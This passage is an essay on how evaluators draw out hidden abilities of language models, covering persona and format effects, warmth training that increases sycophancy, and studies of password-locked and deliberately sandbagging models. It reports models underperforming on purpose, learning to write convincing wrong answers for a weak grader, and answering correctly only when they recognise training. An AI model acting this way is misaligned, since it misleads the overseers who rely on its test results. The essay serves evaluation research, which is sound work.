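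Persona details irrelevant to the task can also affect performance. *Principled Personas* found that adding a name or a colour often lowered it, even in the largest models tested. The persona account doesn't easily explain this, since a person's name shouldn't change how well they do physics. Perhaps any unnecessary text in the prompt can distract a model.

Distraction and sensitivity to wording probably aren't the whole explanation, however. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and compared their answers with those from 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For every model and dataset, answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases.

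An assigned identity can make a model do worse in two ways. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 datasets and found that some social identities severely damaged the models' reasoning. Sometimes a model openly declined, in character, to answer. At other times it answered as usual but made more errors, which could be seen only by comparing scores. Simple changes to the prompt did not remove the bias. The models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different today.

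Even if a persona reliably affects one model, it may affect another differently. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (September 2026). They used seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair being one model at an earlier and a later stage of training. The models chose between answers A and B on matters of opinion, personal decisions and social judgment.

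They measured an attribute's effect as the change in

ln(probability of A / probability of B)

when only that attribute changed. If a cautious persona chooses A half the time and a bold one chooses it 70% of the time, the effect is ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about 0.85.

Zhou and colleagues then estimated how much training had strengthened or weakened each effect, and used those estimates to predict answers to 45 new questions. In two of the seven pairs, separate estimates for each attribute and type of task predicted significantly better than a single multiplier for all of them. But estimates borrowed from another pair, with only their overall strength adjusted, predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, significantly so in 29.

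Rewording the prompt also made old estimates less useful. In all six pairs tested, estimating the effects again worked better than reusing the earlier pattern. The old estimates remained more useful when only the worked examples in the prompt changed. The questions had no correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether effects on accuracy are equally hard to transfer. It gives a reason to doubt that one persona prompt will have the same effect on every model.

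### Training a model to be warm

Developers can also train a persona into a model's parameters, which prompting leaves unchanged. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this at Oxford with Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned all five models on the rewritten replies.

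The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase on these plain questions was 7.4 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the same questions. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models' in each case.

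| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Several controls make warmth the likely cause. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length still left a difference of 7.0 points.

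The cold control also addresses a concern from the imitation study. Learning from another model's text can damage a skill, and Llama, Mistral and Qwen were trained on text that GPT-4o had rewritten. But the cold versions of Llama 70B and Qwen were trained on the same kind of data without a comparable loss of accuracy. GPT-4o also became less accurate when trained to be warm, even though it learned from its own rewriting. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

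Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. When the user stated a mistaken belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. So warmth can reduce accuracy even when the model's parameters stay the same.

### Warm models and pirates

These results seem to conflict with the imitation study, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, where models trained on their own answers in a pirate's voice lost almost no ability. A pirate's voice is at least as noticeable as a warm one, so the size of the change in tone can't explain the difference.

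The two studies mostly used different tests, though. Like the pirate models, the warm models kept their scores on MMLU and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models lost accuracy on other tests, and the pirate models might have lost accuracy on those too.

The meaning of the style probably matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human conversation, warmth often comes with softening hard truths and avoiding disagreement. A model that learns to sound warm may also learn this habit, even from examples that were supposed to keep the facts unchanged. Talking like a pirate has no such link to agreeing or disagreeing. The larger losses when users were sad or mistaken fit this explanation, since a kind person might hesitate to correct someone in those situations.

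### A character that weakens outside the chat

A trained character may also depend on the format in which the model learned it. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, used small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Maiya and colleagues had trained to play sarcastic, poetic, loving and other characters. A separate program classified each model's writing by character.

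The program's score for each character was

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where, for the sarcastic character, P is the share of texts labelled sarcastic that really came from the sarcastic model, and R is the share of that model's texts that the program caught. Averaged over the characters, F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for ordinary chat replies. The same models then worked as agents, making a series of tool calls that ended with sending an email. On the text of those emails, F1 fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Guessing would give about 0.09, so the characters had become much harder to recognize but hadn't disappeared.

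In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop disappeared when the models drafted an email without the agent instructions and tools. This makes it less likely that the drop occurred mainly because the program, which had learned from chat replies, was bad at reading emails. The models were trained on chats, so they may have had too little practice at staying in character while using tools. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

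The ordinary assistant character depends on format too. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation. The model continued the text as though the request were part of a data file for a programming notebook, rather than writing a poem. A model with only pretraining might do something similar.

But some of the assistant's preferences remain even when the model is writing something other than the assistant's replies. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the user would give the assistant a harmless probability problem, and if it landed tails, a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model usually gave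 the two outcomes about equal probability. A test outside the chat format may therefore lose the assistant's helpfulness while keeping some of its reluctance.

### Less able, less willing or only worded differently

A persona that comes only from the prompt can't remove knowledge, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. A model that scores lower on MMLU when told to act as an "expert" should recover those points without the persona. Anyone who uses that prompt still gets the worse performance, but the lower score is weak evidence of what the model could do under a different prompt.

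Refusals are easier to classify. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests by 17.7 percentage points. In *Bias Runs Deep*, a model openly declined questions because of the identity it was playing. Both results are best read as changes in willingness. The silent errors in *Bias Runs Deep* are harder to interpret, because the model may have chosen answers to suit a stereotype or the persona may have interfered with its reasoning.

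Warmth training seems to have made the models less inclined to correct mistaken users. Ibrahim and colleagues asked the same questions with and without a user's mistaken belief, so the additional errors must come mainly from questions the models could otherwise answer. That explanation works less well for the 7.4-point loss on plain questions, where the user had expressed no opinion to contradict. The warm models may have learned a general habit of answering carelessly or lost some knowledge.

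Training warm models briefly on their own earlier replies, as the imitation study did, could help distinguish these possibilities.

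## How can an evaluator tell a missing ability from a hidden one?

Briefly retraining a warm model on its own earlier replies is one way to look for an ability that a test missed, but it takes more effort than many others. An evaluator with an unexplained low score can start with easier changes to the test and train the model only if those fail.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. Its checklist for researchers includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study,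 fixing glaring failures, and reporting both the attempts that helped and those that didn't. The institute also says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a prompt that helps one model may do nothing for another.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

The table shows six steps applied to a hypothetical model, roughly in order of the effort they take. The model starts with a score of 20% on 100 questions about laboratory methods, and must answer each with a JSON object that contains only a short answer. Each step keeps the earlier changes, except that the last returns to a single attempt per question.

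| Step | Score (%) | What the gain suggests | What the evaluator still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the grader | 26 | The grader had rejected six right answers | Any cause other than marking |
| Change the format | 31 | The model does better in prose than in JSON | An untried format would work better still |
| Let it reason before formatting | 48 | It needed room for its working | It needs more room, or is unwilling to answer |
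| Add worked examples | 52 | It had misunderstood what the task required | Better examples would help more |
| Allow eight attempts | 66 | It can solve some problems, but unreliably | Lucky guesses, or successes too rare to appear in eight attempts |
| Fine-tune | 60 | The skill was hidden, or the training taught it | Better training data would raise the score further |

For the first step, NAAIMES advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially from failed or odd runs, and to compare an automated grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample. It also warns that the way a model is being run may make it perform worse. Companies can serve the same model with different settings, and an error in the markup that separates the user's words from the model's can lower scores without any obvious sign. Comparing an early run with the developer's published scores can expose such problems.

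Earlier sections gave evidence that changing the format and leaving room for reasoning can raise a model's score. Fan, for example, found that performance recovered when models reasoned first and formatted their answers afterwards. But an evaluator who gets 30% with each of three formats could still get 50% with a fourth.

Worked examples can help too much if they supply the ability being tested. To address this, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well with the prompt it gets, and possesses one if it would perform well with some reasonable prompt. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the knowledge the task requires. By this definition,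 it's hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried might work.

An evaluator can also write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used this method on models trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. The method partly recovered the hidden skill without further training or any demonstrations.

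Extra attempts reveal skills that a model uses only occasionally, but they don't help on questions where guessing works. On a four-option question, eight blind guesses have about a 90% chance of including at least one right answer (1 − 0.75⁸). Even on open questions, a user benefits from the extra attempts only if they can recognize the right answer.

### Models built to hide a skill

A failed attempt to recover a skill may only mean that the method was poor, so researchers test their methods on models that they know have a hidden skill. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed what the model could do, and the researchers tried to reach that score without using the password.

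On programming and mathematics, where answers are long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. On MMLU, it took a few hundred, probably because each demonstration taught the model only one letter. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker, early Meta model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they saw. An evaluator who fine-tunes a strong model on a weaker one's answers may therefore greatly underestimate the strong model's ability.

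Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, not demonstrations, but it worked less reliably. It can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes gives one. In mathematics, the model that the locked model imitated was so weak that the locked model gave few right answers to learn from.

The researchers got similar results when they used the layout of the questions and answers as the lock instead of a password. If a skill depends on its format by accident, then, a few examples may be enough to unlock it. But the researchers had created those locks by fine-tuning. Small models trained with a lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock, so a dependence on format that goes back to pretraining may be harder to remove.

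A 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues made the test harder by assuming that the evaluators are weaker than the model. In the experiment, which The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes, one team trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when a system prompt told it to. A second team tried to recover its real performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. That team could use answers and marks from two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, plus ten examples it knew were correct.

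| Training | Share of the true ability recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on the weaker models' answers | 85–94%, but 40% in mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B |
| SFT on ten verified examples | 83–99% |
| RL alone | Almost none in most mathematics runs |
| SFT on a weaker model's answers, then RL | 88–99% |

RL alone failed in two ways. When a weaker model graded the answers, the trained model learned to write convincing wrong ones, so its reward rose but its accuracy didn't. When the team rewarded it on the ten verified examples, it hardly ever gave a correct answer, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. A first round of SFT broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, and RL could then reward its correct answers.

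The method worked much less well when the model could tell training from real use. With Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor, the share recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training but still answered wrongly afterwards. If a prompt template or system message appears only during training, the model could use it to tell the two apart.

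Both studies probably make elicitation look easier than it would be with a model that had learned to hide its abilities without anyone intending it. The researchers trained their models directly to hide abilities, so the concealment may be shallow, and Ryd and colleagues used only short, single-step tasks.

### Accident or sandbagging?

A model that scores 20 points lower when answering in JSON because its training data contained little JSON is not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Evaluators need to tell the two apart because a model that deliberately fails one test may also behave differently on others, so they would have to doubt all of its results.

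An evaluator can look for the difference by asking harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same format. If the model scores 20 points lower when answering in JSON on both ordinary and dangerous chemistry, the format is the likely cause. If its score drops only on dangerous chemistry, refusal, unlearning or sandbagging becomes more likely. This check would miss a model that underperforms on everything, because such a model would look weak overall.

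Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people can tell a missing ability from a hidden one. One team built five models. Two, code-named Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the other three were honest. The first team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the sandbaggers, and could compare each model with an honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

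In the first phase, the detectives had 160 hours of work but couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model's real mistakes, so its transcripts looked like a weaker model's. One honest model, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The detectives thought it was 95% likely to be sandbagging, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

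Prompting misled them more than anything else. They tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, which they expected to help only a sandbagger. But the honest models often improved at least as much as Cedar, even with irrelevant prompts, and different prompts helped different models. A jump in score after the prompt changes is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging, though good evidence that the first score was too low.

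Oak sandbagged only on computer-security tasks, and a small difference in how the prompt laid out its tool descriptions triggered the behavior. Nobody could distinguish this from the accidental losses in earlier sections by looking at the scores alone. Taylor and colleagues point out that careless training could also cause unintended underperformance, for instance when a developer tries to unlearn dangerous knowledge and only hides it.

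In the second phase, the detectives could fine-tune the models, and training on a single demonstration of each task exposed Cedar. They still got only two of the five right. Later analysis found that the same training would have revealed Oak's hidden skill too, but the detectives had run out of time to try it on tasks with tools.

A different method, training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, did not raise any scores. Taylor and colleagues note that it had worked on locked models in two earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Earlier work often used training data much closer to the test, which could explain the difference. Like the other studies, *The Elicitation Game* found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations is effective.

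The detectives also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize signs of deception in the models' internal activity. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives in an honest model, so the detectives didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on the task recovers the score whether or not the underperformance was deliberate, so an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do doesn't have to settle that question.

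### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

The main difficulty with fine-tuning is that it can also teach a model new abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more reliable at things already within its reach, and creation as extending that reach. A higher score after SFT or RL could come from either.

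Oak is a clear example because the researchers knew how much ability its lock hid. The trigger raised Oak's score on the security tasks by 13 percentage points, while fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so more than 20 of those points can't have come from removing the lock. One demonstration is far too short to teach computer security, but it may have taught the model to use the tools properly, which it hadn't done well even when unlocked. The 35-point gain is a fair guide to what Oak can do after a little training, but it greatly overstates how much ability was hidden.

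The same training taught several models to play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, but it had given them the answer. Their opponent always made the same moves in the same situation, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by using very few examples. The answers to ten four-option questions contain at most 20 bits of information, so they can't teach a large body of facts. Worked solutions contain more, but ten of them still can't cover much of mathematics. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal way to separate teaching from elicitation, which may eventually replace these rough arguments. But even one example can teach a test's conventions, which can raise an honest model's score. Fine-tuning the honest Llama 3.1 8B on one demonstration raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10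 points.

If a skill appears after a model is trained on a different subject, the training is less likely to have taught it. That is why the recovery of mathematical skill after training on ordinary chat answers was convincing. Cedar also improved by 17 points on the security tasks after training on a single science question. But Oak didn't improve on the security tasks when the detectives trained it on other subjects, so training on unrelated data can fail to reveal a hidden skill.

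Another safeguard is to test the model on questions that weren't in the training data, so it can't score well by memorizing answers. It can still learn how the test is written, as Feng and colleagues showed when their model improved on new questions about authors it had never encountered. Held-out questions are therefore more useful if different people wrote them or they have a different format.

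A model can also end up scoring higher than the teacher whose answers it was trained on. A locked model couldn't have learned from Llama 7B's answers how to do better than Llama 7B, so the extra accuracy must have come mainly from abilities it already had. The same reasoning applies to Ryd and colleagues' first stage of training, in which a large model learned from much smaller ones.

Finally, an evaluator can give the same training to a control model known to lack the skill. If the suspected model's score rises from 20% to 55% while the control's rises from 20% to 30%, about 10 of the 35 points could come from learning the test, and the other 25 are better evidence of a hidden skill. This subtraction assumes that both models learn equally fast, which is doubtful if one is much larger. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were a better control because they matched the unfiltered models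 in size and general training, but few evaluators have the resources to train a control model from scratch.

### The same examples in a different layout

The layout of the training examples can also change the result. In the 2024 chess experiment described earlier, models fine-tuned on the same games played worse when the moves alternated between user and assistant than when they stood in a single block. The researchers saw a risk for safety testing: if many outsiders each try their own format, one of them may find a much better one than the evaluator used. Evaluators usually fine-tune in one format and assume that nobody else will do much better for the same money.

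A follow-up the same year looked for the effect in a simpler task. It fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to label 256 tweets as positive or negative, using an uninformative prompt that only asked the model to evaluate the text. The tweets stayed the same, but the labels came in four versions:

- "Positive" and "Negative"
- 1 for positive and 0 for negative
- 0 for positive and 1 for negative
- "Horizontal" for positive and "Vertical" for negative

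With all four versions, the model learned to label new tweets, and this ability carried over to French. But when models were prompted to output the opposite of their evaluation, only those trained with the first two versions ever succeeded. An evaluator who looked only at ordinary test tweets would have thought the four versions equally good.

The effect is real in these two cases, but nobody knows how often it would matter in a safety test. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of chess games in one notation, so chess may be unusually sensitive to layout. The tweet experiment used a small, uniform set of examples and deliberately strange labels. The researcher hoped to use the idea to show that earlier safety evaluations had missed something, but reported that this hadn't worked so far. Fine-tuning in two or three sensible layouts would still be an easy precaution.

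### Comparing formats on the same questions

After trying several formats, an evaluator has to decide which differences are real. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in prose and again in JSON, with these invented results:

| | Right in JSON | Wrong in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in prose** | 45 | 15 |
| **Wrong in prose** | 5 | 35 |

The model gets 60% in prose and 50% in JSON. If the evaluator treats these as two unrelated tests, the standard error of the difference is

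√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 7.0 points

The 10-point difference is then only 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. But the model answered the same questions both times, and 80 of them gave the same result in both formats. A paired analysis uses this information, and the standard error becomes

√(15 + 5 − (15 − 5)²/100) / 100 = 4.4 points

The difference is now 2.3 standard errors. McNemar's test, which ignores the 80 questions on which the formats agree, gives a similar result. If format made no difference, each of the other 20 would be equally likely to favour prose or JSON, and a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as a sandbagger only if it scored at least 10 points higher with its trigger and the difference was significant under McNemar's test on 100 samples.

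*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired analysis wherever practical because it makes comparisons more precise without requiring more data. Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary between runs. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging each question's results over five successive versions of the model saved during training raised a paired difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

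Rewording questions doesn't replace adding more of them, though. An evaluator who tries ten wordings of 100 questions gets 1,000 answers, but these aren't independent, because a model that doesn't know a fact will probably fail all ten wordings. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, when it estimates the uncertainty. It also cites Messing, who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

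### The bias from reporting the best of many formats

Elicitation involves trying many formats and keeping the best, which produces a bias of its own. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in each of ten formats, and the evaluator tests each format on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. Some formats will score above 50% by luck and others below, and the evaluator will pick one of the lucky ones. The highest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is

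50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%

The evaluator would report about 58% and might conclude that one format had revealed almost 8 points of hidden ability, although all the formats are equally good. The table shows how this error changes with the number of formats and questions.

| Formats tried | Average lead of the best, in standard errors | Best score with 100 questions per format (%) | Best score with 400 questions per format (%) |
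|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 61.2 | 55.6 |

Most evaluators use the same questions for every format. This makes the bias smaller, because a hard set of questions lowers all the scores together and only the remaining differences between formats contribute to the bias. If the errors of any two formats have a correlation of r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, the best of ten formats would score 53.8% on average instead of 57.7%.

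Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured it by comparing two equally good systems, one of which got more attempts. Reporting the best attempt inflated the score by 1.5 points with three attempts and 4.0 points with 50. The ratio between those figures is almost exactly what the table predicts. This bias could make a new model seem more dangerous than an old one just because evaluators tried more prompts on the new one.

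The bias can be larger when a system searches for improvements over many rounds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep those that score well. After 19 rounds, scores on the questions used for selection overstated the systems' progress by 10.8 points with 16 questions, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

This bias can arise without the model learning anything. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it comes entirely from using the same data to choose the prompt and to report its score. The bias also affects fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues' detectives trained models on one demonstration for many rounds and kept the version with the largest gain on the evaluation, so some of the smaller gains in honest models may have been luck.

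An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the format on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. In the example, the chosen format would then average 50% on the new questions, as it should. NAAIMES calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for early experiments, then using 70–80% of the questions to tune the prompts and settings and 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator shouldn't look at the final set during tuning.

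On a small test, this remedy makes the final score less precise. If only 25 of 100 questions are left for that score, its standard error is 10 points, so the unbiased estimate could easily be further from the truth than the biased one. NAAIMES presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each set usually matters more. An evaluator who can't write more questions can split the same ones many times, each time choosing on one part and scoring on the other, and average the results. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, a method based on repeated splits kept the bias to 0.4 points or less, even with 50 attempts.

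## Which score is the true ability, and what can a low one prove?

An evaluator who has fixed the grader, tried several formats and compared them fairly may still have two very different scores for one model. In Fan's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of a set of hard mathematics problems in prose and 53% when it had to fill in a long JSON form. Suppose the questions had been about dangerous laboratory work, and the developer had promised strict safeguards for any model scoring 70% or more. The prose score would trigger the safeguards and the JSON score wouldn't, although neither score is wrong.

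There are at least four ways to decide which number counts, and each has a good argument behind it.

### The best score anyone can get

One answer is that a model's ability is the best it can do with any feasible elicitation. Someone who wants dangerous help and gets poor answers from a JSON form will simply ask in prose, so a developer who reported only the 53% would badly understate what that person could get. On this view, the model's ability is at least 89%, and it needs the safeguards.

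The best known score shows only that a model can do "at least" that well, because someone may find a better method later. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release, so the score can rise without any change to the model. What is "feasible" also depends on who is testing. A student with a free evening would probably get a different score from a government laboratory with a year.

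A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the answer, such as by telling the model to choose C on a test where C is always right. The dictionary in the earlier translation example didn't count for the same reason.

### The score in the format people will use

Another answer is that what matters is how well the model performs in practice. Psychologists say a test has ecological validity when its conditions resemble real life. Suppose a company offers the model only inside a program that requires the long JSON form. Its customers get the 53% performance, so the score for prose answers doesn't measure the product they use.

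That is a sound reason to report the lower number, but only while the product stays the same. The 53% depended on an output limit of 2,048 tokens, and Haiku scored 84% on the same form when Fan raised the limit. An engineer could push the product over the danger threshold by making the same change, and someone who stole the model's parameters wouldn't have to use the form at all. The 53% is therefore a fair score for the product as configured, but it understates what the model can do.

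### An ability behind the scores

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (having an ability) from performance (displaying it). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same distinction when comparing people with machines. An English speaker who gets lost in a long, nested sentence still knows English grammar and has only run out of working memory. But if that person can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, it may be because they don't know the language.

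When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. Babies also drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but their poor control of their hands may hide what they know.

Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers removed that obstacle by teaching a chimpanzee called Nim to use sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar. This second failure is much better evidence of a missing ability, because it remained after researchers changed how Nim could answer.

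A JSON form can be the same kind of obstacle for a language model. Haiku's recovery with a higher token limit suggests that it could do the mathematics all along, so its competence is almost certainly above 70%. We can also use an account based on competence to predict scores in untried formats, which we can't do with a list of past scores by itself.

Deciding which obstacles are superficial is harder. Many people can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, and we could treat the paper as part of the skill or as a convenience. The same question arises for a model that does much of its calculation in its written reasoning. Some skills may not exist apart from a particular answer style. Ryd's chess models lost much of a new skill when they had to answer in a different style, and nobody has shown that they had an ability to play that was independent of style.

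Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* describes a capabilities evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it tried. This definition helps separate refusals from failures, and we can apply it without deciding whether models have intentions. For example, if a model's answer changes when the numbers in a problem change but not when only the wording does, the model is probably working on the problem.

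But Haiku would probably pass that check in JSON too, because it tried to solve the problems and failed, often by running out of tokens. A definition based on trying still has to specify the conditions of the attempt, including whether the model answers in prose or JSON.

### A profile of scores

The last answer is that there is no single ability, only a pattern of results. Li and colleagues define a capability as a model's stable performance across groups of similar test conditions, which they call capability slices.

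*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, gives a model three scores on each task: how often it succeeds without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps that the task depends on, and with wrong answers to those steps. Suppose a task asks how much sales rose between two bars on a chart, and a model answers correctly 40% of the time by itself, 90% when given the correct heights of the bars, and 25% when given wrong ones. The model can evidently subtract but often misreads the chart, which we couldn't tell from the 40% alone.

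A profile is the most complete record, but it doesn't say whether a model with scores of 89% and 53% is over a threshold of 70%. Averaging is one way to get a verdict. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance over a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and survives minor rewording. If a share p of the prompts ask for prose and the rest for JSON, the example model's average is

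53 + 36p

which reaches 70 when p is about 47%. An evaluator who used prose for half of the prompts would get 71%, and one who used it for 40% would get 67%. A safety decision shouldn't depend on that choice, because an attacker can use prose every time.

Profiles also require a lot of testing. Four output formats, each with and without written reasoning, under three token limits and with five personas, make 120 combinations. Testing 100 questions in each would take 12,000 answers.

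| Account | Ability of the example model | Over 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible elicitation | At least 89% | Yes |
| Format of actual use | 53% in a product with the fixed form and limit | No, until the product changes |
| Underlying competence | Not directly measured, but probably near 89% or higher | Almost certainly |
| Profile | 89% in prose, 53% in JSON | Needs a further rule |

An evaluator can use different accounts for different purposes. The best elicited score is the right one for deciding whether a determined person could get dangerous help, while the score in actual use is better for deciding whether a product works. Competence is most useful as a hypothesis about which format to try next. The 53% alone doesn't show, on any of these accounts, that the model would stay below 70% without the form.

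### What a failed test has to establish

Developers often need to infer from a failed test that a model can't do something. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats this as setting an upper limit on harm. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a similar but safer task, gets the best performance it can from the model, and uses the result to estimate the most harm the model could do in a particular setting.

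A low score supports a claim of inability only if several things hold:

- The evaluators got at least as much out of the model as any likely user or attacker would.
- They tried the formats that such a person would use, or that the model would use when working as an agent.
- The model didn't underperform on purpose.
- The test was no harder than the dangerous activity itself.

A short calculation shows how much depends on these conditions. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model could reach the danger threshold under some format within an attacker's reach. Let m be the probability that the test would miss this and give a low score anyway. If a model without the ability always scores low, then after a low score

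P(has the ability) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The table starts from p = 50%.

| Chance that the test misses the ability | Chance that the model has it after a low score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

Fan's long form with its low token limit would be close to the bottom row for a model like Haiku. Running it ten times would give a precise estimate of 53% but almost no evidence about whether the model could reach 70% in prose. A second test helps only if it is likely to fail for a different reason. Multiple-choice letters and forced function calls could fail for the same reason, because both may leave the model no room to reason.

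A safety margin can help when elicitation is imperfect. The JSON score is 17 points below the threshold, but this form lowered Haiku's score by 36 points. To allow for a loss that large, the developer would need a JSON score below 34%. The developer also couldn't safely base the margin on another model's loss, since the same form lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 28 points and hardly affected Sonnet 4.6 in Fan's main runs.

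Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of the people doing the elicitation with an attacker's. A hundred full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for a few terrorists working alone, but not for the whole machine-learning community. If a developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can repeat the tests as methods improve and react if the scores rise. Once it has published the parameters, it can still repeat the tests but can't take the model back.

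Fine-tuning can also fail to show a model's full ability, because models may do worse when they imitate a human demonstration than when they use methods that suit them better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to work like those experts might lower its score.

### Ruling out deliberate failure

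Redwood Research calls underperformance "unconcentrated" if it also appears on the ordinary tasks used to train a model to be helpful. Training can then remove it. Much of the drop in performance from answering in JSON is unconcentrated, because it also affects harmless mathematics. The training would have to include JSON to fix it. A model that failed only on the most important safety tests would be much harder to correct.

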